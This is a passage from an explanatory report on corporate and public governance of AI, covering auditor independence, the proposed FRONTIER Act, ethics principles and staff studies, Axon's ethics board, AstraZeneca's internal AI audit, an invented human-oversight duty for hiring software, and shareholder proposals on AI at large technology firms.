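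Refusing payment removes only part of an assessor's conflict of interest. Until at least 2025, METR did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needed their permission for access. An assessor whose work depends entirely on access has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it.

The proposed remedies differ in how much choice they leave to the developer. The mildest are financial rules that bar the auditor and developer from owning shares in each other and bar fees that depend on the audit's result. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so if it still holds that stake, these rules would prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not OpenAI. Desai would add disclosure of commercial ties before work starts and independent review of the auditors' quality.

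A stronger remedy is to let a public body decide who may be an auditor. According to Transparency Coalition, California passed laws in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and to bar anyone not on a state register from selling AI audits, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing. If the state can revoke an auditor's licence, the auditor has a reason to resist pressure from the client.

The strongest remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully when they were randomly assigned to plants and paid from a common fund. None of the American measures removes the company's choice.

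### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into US law is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside check, depending on the size of the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the thresholds.

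The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each "large" frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer is large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, though it could restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a justification for each redaction.

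This audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so a company with a vague or lax framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. Used alone, the audit might encourage companies to promise less.

To deal with that, the second check would require a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. These verifiers would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not ask for changes to the final version before an official saw it. The developer would have 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the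 verifier another seven to say whether the answer was good enough. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This partly offsets their desire to please the client, though it may lead cautious verifiers to fill their reports with minor warnings.

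One weakness is the standard that verifiers would apply. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, but weighing a new drug or a faster economy against a small and unknown chance of mass death is a political judgement. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers from the same evidence. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would issue the licences, could reduce such disagreement with rules on how to assess risk, but verifiers would still have to make that judgement.

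The other weakness is that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, though only from a licensed list. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, since they would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification. He also wants companies to keep records at the time they make decisions, because otherwise oversight begins too late. His point about records seems right, since the auditors in the invented example above could test the 24-hour rule only because the software had stored the time of every review.

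CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. OpenAI may sincerely want the audits. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in this area, which any company operating nationally would welcome.

In July, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size. The audits cover only compliance and do not start until January 2028.

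The FRONTIER Act is not law. It went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The signatories of the accord promised to hire auditors of their own choosing by 31 December 2026, three days before Congress ends.

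## Turning ethics principles into duties: AstraZeneca and studies of company staff

An auditor needs something to check a company against. Frontier developers have safety frameworks, but many companies that only use AI start from a page of ethics principles that commit them to being fair, transparent and accountable. Employees cannot follow a principle until someone works out what it requires them to do, and companies have found this harder than writing the principles.

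### Agreement on words

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. The guidelines were converging on a few words, mainly transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed on what the words meant and how to act on them.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that principles alone cannot make AI ethical. He compared AI with medicine, which has similar-looking principles. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional tradition. A doctor who betrays a patient can be sued or struck off. An AI developer's first loyalty is usually to an employer, whose interests may conflict with those of the people the system affects, and developers have no professional licence that can be revoked.

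*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) points out that agreement on a word can also hide a political disagreement. For example, two companies can both promise fairness while one means treating every applicant identically and the other means hiring equal shares of men and women.

Principles still give employees grounds to object, and outsiders can quote them back at the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, think principles would be more useful if someone could issue binding interpretations of them. An ethics board might rule, for example, that releasing an easily misused model would violate Google's principle "be socially beneficial", rather than leave the interpretation to the people who want to release the model.

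### Reading a code of ethics

The simplest way to try to get staff to act on a principle is to show it to them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether this works, using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing.

Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. In one,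 they could either copy data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home or stay late at the office.

The code made no detectable difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In the hard-drive case, 84% of professionals chose the office whether or not they had seen the code. Inattention does not easily explain the result among students, because it stayed the same when the researchers left out two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent thirty seconds on the company description.

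The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a question that split people evenly, and correcting for 11 separate tests would raise that threshold. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code had more effect than a general appeal to ethics. Participants only reported what they would do, without a deadline to meet or a manager to please. In earlier experiments in other fields, several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect. Still, anyone who claims that circulating a code will change developers' decisions now needs to provide evidence.

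Another of the 11 situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Twelve of the other 44 students had agreed, as had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned Volkswagen. Students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway. But McNamara and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a familiar disaster may influence developers more than a rule does.

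### What staff do with the templates

Controlled experiments like this one are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. Of these, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. The studies suggest that staff have become more aware of the subject and companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but many staff still lack training and support from their organisations.

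This is decent evidence that companies adopted these measures and some evidence that they use them. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether a toolkit changed a product, and interviewees who volunteer probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had put real effort into templates, workflows and training. One data scientist, filling in a system design template, skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the risk assessment template only if she had to. Another team filled in its templates retrospectively, purely to show clients that it had complied.

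That last team would trouble an auditor most, because an auditor who counted completed templates would find a full set and might conclude that the process worked. The auditor would have to check the dates to see that nobody had used the templates while there was still time to change anything.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to give such people a reason to care. They built a tool that uses a language model to write short, alarming stories about systems like the one the reader is building. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers compared these stories with blander ones in a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Those who read the alarming stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms and identified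 five times as many new categories of harm.

The study found large effects in a small group, so they will probably shrink when someone repeats it. It also measured attention and ideas, and a developer can list many harms without fixing any. Still, the result fits the Volkswagen finding, and a company could try the method cheaply.

### Review boards that can refuse

A developer's enthusiasm matters less if the project needs someone else's approval. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight came from organisations with a committee that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

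Five of the eight committees could stop a project. The other three, including those in technology and government, could only advise. Both finance committees reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. One finance interviewee said a low-risk model might get approval almost at once and a complicated one within a month. At one health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year for a tool that worked with electronic patient records.

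When asked what made such governance succeed, ten of the 17 interviewees named ties to the organisation's existing bodies and methods. Banks, for example, already employed risk officers to check their statistical models. An AI system could go through the same review, which developers were used to, and be checked by people whose right to reject it they already accepted. Six interviewees named support from senior leaders, and a few thought it was the most important factor.

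Existing oversight bodies are not always suited to AI. Some people have proposed that institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects in research, oversee AI ethics. No interviewee thought these boards sufficient, because they cover only research, exempt many data projects and do not follow a system after its launch.

The most common obstacle, named by 13 of the 17, was money. Review slows development, and several interviewees said that their organisations prioritised speed. Some feared that governance staff would be among the first to lose their jobs in a downturn, partly because it is hard to show in a performance review that someone prevented a disaster.

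Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. They may be right, but their evidence is the opinions of a few people, some of them recruited at a conference on fairness and accountability. Banks and hospitals also have to satisfy regulators, so their boards may work because of the regulators. The boards' own measures do not establish whether they are effective. Boards counted reviews, tools registered or overdue findings, and one treated the absence of public failures as success, but nobody could say what number would be good enough. One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which comes closest to measuring a board's effect on decisions. A list of what developers changed because of each review would be better evidence.

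### Axon's advisers

Axon makes Taser electroshock weapons and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police. For several years it had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, which could advise the company but not overrule it.

At first the board's advice seems to have influenced Axon. In 2019 the company decided not to put facial recognition on its cameras, after the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

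The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop mass shootings and station them in schools and other public places, under constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered that use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

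Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

The resignations stopped Smith, at least for a while, after the vote had failed to. The members' real power was that they could embarrass the company by leaving, but they could do so only once, and afterwards Axon no longer had to show them the next version of the plan. In September 2022 it set up a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive, to comment on "a limited number of products per year". In April 2023 the company was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by its 2022–23 annual report.

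Facial recognition also came back, with Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announcing a limited trial with Axon's cameras in December 2025. The cameras checked faces against police watch lists of about 7,000 people, according to Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith called the trial early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman replied that Axon should publish the evaluations behind that claim.

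Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras for six years. For a board with no formal power, that is a substantial effect on a company's decisions, even if public opposition to the technology helped. But Axon could reverse the decision without anyone's consent. A veto would have helped only if the company could not abolish the board that held it. Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, according to Schuett and colleagues' guide to ethics boards.

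Axon had gone further than many companies by turning a vague wish for ethical advice into a definite duty to consult its ethics board. But it set no consequence for breaking that duty, so the board's members had to impose one themselves by resigning.

### AstraZeneca decides what counts as AI

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to look for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months following its attempt to govern these systems, sitting in on weekly meetings and interviewing 18 people. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) covers the same events from a position closer to the company, since three of its five authors worked there. AstraZeneca also funded the lead researcher's doctorate. These ties could have biased the accounts, though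 both are fairly frank about what went wrong.

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published principles saying that the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document then divided each principle into smaller statements. Under fairness, for example, the company promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", and under the last principle it promised that humans would oversee its systems.

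These statements are more specific than the word "fair", but they contain no numbers, names or dates. A team that tried to find a better dataset and failed would still have kept the promise about datasets.

AstraZeneca also had to decide which systems the principles covered. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would exclude risky systems, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would burden well-established methods with too much paperwork. One manager insisted that their team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

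After what Mökander, Sheth and colleagues call countless meetings, AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and instead listed capabilities, with examples. The rules cover an automated test that helps decide which patients go into which arm of a clinical trial, but not a simple statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. The company then sorted the covered systems into low, medium and high risk, depending on the harm they could do and how far they made decisions without human judgement.

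This was sensible, because employees could compare their own project with the examples without first settling a philosophical question. But it did not give the company a complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors could not draw a random sample of projects to examine closely. They had to rely on the business areas to suggest projects, and a manager with a badly run project would have had good reason not to mention it.

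### Who was responsible

AstraZeneca's business areas work largely independently, and the company let each one design its own AI governance so long as it fitted the principles. A few central bodies supported them:

- The Responsible AI Consultancy Service advised project teams, taught staff about the risks and monitored how teams governed their projects.
- The AI Resolution Board reviewed high-risk uses.
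- The research division's data office kept an online "playbook" with guidance on building, testing and using AI systems.

The people closest to a system usually understand it best, which is a good argument for this arrangement. But it also meant that staff in different areas interpreted "risk" differently. Researchers who handled patient data thought first of harm to patients, and some heard "AI ethics" as another name for data protection. Sales staff thought of money and contracts. Two areas could therefore apply the same three risk levels carefully and still rate similar systems differently.

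The two accounts differ somewhat on the remedy. Mökander and Floridi would make checks against laws and regulations uniform across the company and let each area adapt its open-ended questions about risk. Mökander and colleagues doubt that a multinational can always audit every area against the same rules, so they would give every area the same risk audit and let managers justify their choices. The second approach is easier to run, but it makes it easier for a persuasive manager to explain a problem away.

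### The audit and what it could not measure

In the last quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca's internal audit department had an outside professional services firm examine how well the company was following its principles. The firm looked at governance across the company and then more closely at selected projects. It interviewed managers and read documents, but it did not examine code or data or test any system's output. One employee complained that the auditors were only discussing assumptions and paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

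The complaint was partly unfair. If a company can't say who approved a system or what data went into it, code review won't fix that. The auditors also asked open questions instead of using yes-or-no checklists. For example, they asked what evidence would show that a system was fair. The answers led to follow-up questions that a checklist would have missed.

The audit found that, a year after the directors had published the principles, some parts of the company still did not know the compliance document existed. It also found that nobody could say much about systems AstraZeneca had bought or built with partners. When the auditors asked what data had gone into one of these systems, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data."

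The second weakness is probably more serious, because if a company's rules apply in practice only to systems it builds, managers have a reason to outsource the projects most likely to fail a review. Mökander and Floridi recommend writing the ethics requirements into purchasing criteria and contracts. A large customer such as AstraZeneca can insist on that, but a small firm buying from a large AI developer may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

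The audit also had an effect before it began. Because managers knew it was coming, they talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures they could show the auditors. Some staff worried that passing the audit had become the aim. That is a real danger, but some of those areas might have done nothing without a deadline.

AstraZeneca took more than six months to write the principles and another year to spread them through the company. About four full-time staff coordinated the work in 2020 and 2021. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 hours of employees' time, roughly one person's working year, plus the auditing firm's fee. That is a tiny burden for a company with annual revenue of $26 billion, but it would be a noticeable one for a start-up with 50 employees.

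It is unknown whether patients or staff were any better off. Mökander and Floridi described the difficulties of the audit but did not try to measure its effect on how the systems behaved. They also warn that an audit of procedures cannot verify how a system that keeps learning will affect people over time. Such an audit would struggle to find a failure like the racial bias in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen levels. Researchers discovered that bias by comparing readings, not by asking manufacturers about their procedures.

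AstraZeneca could have learned more by testing a few of its systems on different groups of patients before the new rules took effect and again a year later. Without that comparison, the case is good evidence that the company adopted the rules and partial evidence that it put them into practice. One employee said the governance team had raised new points to consider when developing a system, which hints that the team affected decisions but does not establish it.

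### Making "human oversight" a duty

In an invented example, an employer makes the same promise of human oversight as AstraZeneca, but for software that screens job applicants. The employer receives 10,000 applications a year, and the software recommends rejecting 7,000 of them.

"Human oversight" could mean that someone can switch the software off, that a manager reads a monthly report, or that a person makes each decision. The employer chooses the third meaning, but only for rejections, because a wrongly rejected applicant has no later interview where the mistake could be corrected.

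| Part of the duty | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A trained recruiter reads every application that the software would reject and makes the decision. The recruiter does not see the software's recommendation, and the pile includes some applications that the software would accept. |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, by name, who has the authority to switch the software off. |
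| Threshold | Each quarter the pile also contains 50 invented applications from people who meet the advertised requirements. Recruiters must accept at least 40. |
| Record | The system stores the recruiter's name, the decision, a one-sentence reason and the time spent, at the moment of the decision. |
| Check | Internal audit, which reports to the board of directors, writes the invented applications and counts the results. |
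| Consequence | If recruiters accept fewer than 40, the head of recruitment switches the software off by the next working day. Recruiters reread every rejection since the last passed test, and the company contacts anyone it wrongly turned down. |

The threshold is the most important part of the requirement, because without it a recruiter could comply by clicking "reject" 7,000 times. A recruiter who recognises 90% of qualified applicants would fail the test by chance only about once in 100 quarters, while one who recognises 70% would pass about 8% of the time and so would usually be caught within a quarter or two.

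Suppose that recruiters accept only 36 of the 50 one spring. According to the records, they spent an average of 25 seconds on each application, although the employer had planned for three minutes. Reading 7,000 applications a year at the planned pace would take 350 hours, and the head of recruitment had cut the staff meant to do it. The software is switched off, so the company can no longer promise oversight without paying for it. The head of recruitment can restore the hours and let recruiters retake the test, or can argue to senior managers that careful reading is not worth the expense.

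This is a lot of procedure for one promise, and a company that did the same for every sentence in its principles would have little time for other work. It makes more sense to start with the few systems that can seriously harm someone.

### The judgement that remains

The duty involves choices that the words "human oversight" don't settle. Recruiters can turn away one qualified applicant in five and still pass. Raising the pass mark to 45 would protect more applicants but take more of the recruiters' time, so somebody has to decide how much time the company should spend on giving applicants a fair chance when it will never employ most of them.

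Deciding who is qualified is harder still. A job advertisement might ask for five years of recent experience, and an applicant might have ten years of experience but have spent the last six looking after her children. Recruiters will learn to accept people like her if the internal auditors include them among the 50 test applications. Otherwise, recruiters can reject all of them and still get full marks every quarter.

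Suppose an employer requires five recent years of experience, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. If 300 of the men and 200 of the women meet the requirement, applying it identically to everyone lets through 30% of the men and 20% of the women. To let through equal shares, the employer would have to relax the rule or hold men and women to different standards. People have defended both identical treatment and equal shares as fair, but this employer cannot have both while it keeps the rule. A bias-audit formula like New York City's would show that women got through at two-thirds of the men's rate, but it would not test whether the job needs five recent years of experience.

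Mökander and Floridi found that AstraZeneca's audit was most productive when company experts and auditors argued about how to measure a system's properties. They concluded that such measures are mainly useful for provoking this kind of argument, not for certifying a system as ethical. The invented employer could have this argument before it starts using the software, and publish who chose the experience rule and why. An applicant who had been away for six years could then dispute the stated reason, which is easier than disputing a promise to be fair.

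## Shareholder proposals on AI

Investors can also ask a company to account for how it handles AI. In the United States they usually do this through a shareholder proposal, a request, put to a shareholder vote, that the company do or report something. Every AI proposal at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon has failed. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed abolishing the rule that puts such proposals on the ballot.

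### From a $2,000 stake to the ballot

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, on a form the company sends out beforehand, so a proposal left off the form has little chance of passing. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include proposals from small investors, such as anyone who has held at least $2,000 of shares for three years.

Votes on these proposals are usually advisory because state law puts the board, not the shareholders, in charge of the business. Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that proposals ordering a company to act are generally improper under state law, so filers phrase nearly all proposals as requests. A board can lawfully ignore a request that 90% of shareholders support, although directors who do so may lose votes when they stand for re-election.

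A company can leave out some kinds of shareholder proposal, such as those about its ordinary business operations. For decades, companies first asked whether the SEC's staff would object, which made the SEC the "de facto arbiter" of the process (Toniolo 2026, *The Impact of SEC Punting*).

Managers and filers can negotiate privately in the months between filing and voting. Managers would rather avoid a public count of dissatisfied shareholders, and a filer may prefer a modest promise to a likely defeat. If they reach a deal, the filer withdraws the proposal before the vote. Vote totals therefore miss some of proposals' influence, and outsiders often cannot see what the company promised. In 2025 filers withdrew three of the twelve proposals that Amazon had tried to exclude, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon offered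 them anything.

### What investors asked for

In December 2023 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and about 21% of votes supported the proposal. Microsoft published a report on its responsible AI work in May 2024, but it had promised that report in July 2023, before the vote.

The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, did better at Apple in February 2024. Its proposal asked the company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple had tried to exclude the proposal, but SEC staff refused to approve the exclusion. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British investor Legal & General, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*.

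At the same meeting, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, promised to say more about the company's plans for generative AI later in the year. Rathbones, an investor that voted for the proposal, calls this a good sign in its account, *Apple*. In June Apple published four short principles for responsible AI and details of its new AI features. The principles met part of the AFL-CIO's request, but they are weak evidence that the proposal affected a decision, because Apple was about to launch AI products and would have had to describe them anyway.

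The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative campaign group, has since asked companies to report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to train their AI. The proposal won about 36% of votes at Microsoft in December 2024 but 11.57% at Apple two months later, according to PRI, a network of investors. Microsoft was already facing lawsuits over training data, which may explain the difference.

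At Amazon, shareholders rejected a 2025 proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, GeekWire reported. A request for a report on whether Amazon could meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI won more support, with 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. Similar requests in 2026 won about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. All three boards opposed these requests, saying the companies already disclosed enough, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

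Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. The 2026 fall was largely due to new proposals that drew very little support, such as a request for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon. Support for resubmitted proposals barely changed, so the fall probably does not mean that investors lost interest. NLPC's request, for example, went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet.

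Investors also seem reluctant to tell a board how to organise itself. In 2026 only 3.7% of votes at Alphabet supported making the audit committee formally responsible for AI. Glass Lewis suggests that investors doubted this would solve a clear problem and worried that audit committees already had too much to do.

### Counting the votes that founders do not control

Founders' shares with extra votes make support among outside shareholders look smaller than it is. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes, and NLPC's proposal won 10.2%. If he cast all his votes against it, that 10.2% came from the remaining 39.2%, which means about 26% of outside votes supported the proposal.

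The simple calculation still underestimates outside support if many outsiders do not vote. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry 58.9% of the company's total votes. If all Class B holders voted in June 2026, they cast about 68% of the votes counted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from SEC filings, uses actual turnout to estimate outside support.

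| Request to Alphabet, 2026 | Filer | Official support | Estimated outside support | Board's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | NLPC | 12.2% | 37.6% | Existing controls are comprehensive |
| Report on risks of AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% | The company's AI principles already reduce the risk |
| Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee |
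| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% | Sustainability reports cover it |

These estimates are upper limits because they assume that every Class B share voted against the proposals. If some Class B holders voted in favour or did not vote, outside support was lower. Even at the upper limit, none of the four proposals would have passed if the founders' extra votes had not counted. A proposal to give every share one vote would have passed, with an estimated 96% of outside votes, compared with 31% in the official count.

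The founders' votes may matter more for whether shareholders can raise a topic again. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal on a topic that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if the topic won less than 15% the second time. At Alphabet, 15% of all votes is about 46% of outside votes. According to the analysis of Alphabet's meeting, NLPC's proposal should qualify for 2027, but it won 12.2% on a second vote, so Alphabet could exclude it.

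In October 2025 Alphabet set up a board committee for risk and compliance, which met once that year. A lawsuit explains this better than the proposal on the audit committee does. Earlier in 2025 Alphabet had settled shareholders' claims over its breaches of competition law by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for it. The same analysis suggests that the proposal influenced Alphabet, because the company set up the committee and cited it when opposing the proposal.

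Proposals have even less force at two leading frontier developers. Rule 14a-8 does not cover OpenAI, whose shares are not listed, and no proposal can win at Anthropic without its founders' votes.

### What happens when investors do get their way

The best causal evidence on proposals comes from close votes. A company where a proposal passes with 51% support is probably much like one where it fails with 49%, so a narrow result works as a natural experiment. In *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe used close votes to study proposals about corporate governance, such as removing takeover defences. When a proposal narrowly passed, the company's shares rose about 1.3% more than when one narrowly failed. Boards do not adopt every proposal that passes, and the researchers estimated that adopting one added about 2.8% to a company's value.

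*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examines a large investor's records of its private talks with US companies. Between 1999 and 2009, the investor made 2,152 requests to 613 companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and judged 18% of them successful. In the year after first contact, share returns were about 7 percentage points higher than expected when a request succeeded, and no different from expected when it failed. This is weaker evidence than the close votes provide, because companies that agreed to a request may have been better run or about to do well anyway.

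Both studies mainly measure changes in share prices and whether investors got what they asked for. Neither measures safety. If a developer delayed a dangerous model and lost sales, its share price could fall even though the decision was right.

Some evidence suggests that investor pressure can reduce harm to outsiders. In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma found that factories released less toxic pollution after New York City's pension funds targeted their owners. The researchers could measure this because US factories must report their releases every year, but AI developers publish no comparable count of the harm their models do.

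Nobody appears to have shown that investor pressure improves the management of AI risk. Researchers cannot yet use the close-vote method to test this, because too few AI proposals have come near 50% support. One of the highest votes, at Netflix in 2024, was about 43%. Researchers could instead compare companies that received an AI proposal with similar ones that did not, and check whether the first group later tested its systems more thoroughly. They would have to account for filers picking companies already in the news.

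### Whether investors gain from safety

Campaigners often tell other investors that managing AI risk will protect the value of their shares. This is true of some risks, such as copyright lawsuits, fines, security breaches and lost customers, because the company itself bears the costs. NLPC's proposal on training data addresses these costs most directly, and according to Glass Lewis it had more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta. But people who lose their jobs to a model, or are fooled by a fabricated video, can rarely make the developer compensate them.

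Shareholders also escape most of the cost of a very large disaster, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose releasing a model early would add $20 billion to the value of a $1 trillion developer, but with a 1% chance of a disaster that bankrupts the developer and takes $5 trillion off the value of other listed companies. The expected loss to the developer's shareholders is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so they can still expect to profit from the early release.

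An investor that owns 5% of every listed company should reach the opposite conclusion, because its share of the gain is $1 billion and its share of the expected loss is 5% of $60 billion, or $3 billion. Such an investor also gains little when one developer beats another to a release, because it owns shares in both.

This argument has some force, since pension funds and index funds do own shares across nearly the whole market. But they have a financial reason to care about harm, including deaths and the loss of political freedom, only if it lowers share prices. If AI replaces workers and raises profits, an owner of the whole market may gain.

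The people who cast the votes may also have little to gain. A fund manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only $1 million more a year by protecting $2 billion of clients' money, and would have to pay staff to study AI companies and argue with them. Lindsey Stewart, an analyst at Morningstar, told ESG Investor that BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the biggest managers of index funds, had probably not supported the 2024 proposal at Apple. Norway's fund, which also invests across world markets, supported it.

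### Fewer proposals, and perhaps no rule

Investors filed about 789 proposals of all kinds in 2026, down 17% from 951 in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). About 7% of those that went to a vote won a majority. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) found that filings on environmental, social and workforce matters fell by more than 30%. But the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose to double figures for the first time.

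One likely reason for the overall fall is that the SEC's staff stopped answering most requests to exclude proposals in November 2025, so filers could no longer count on the staff to settle disputes with companies. Years of declining support may also have discouraged them. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that the season showed the staff's involvement was unnecessary. He pointed out that companies had excluded proposals at about the usual rate and that filers had brought only six lawsuits, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*.

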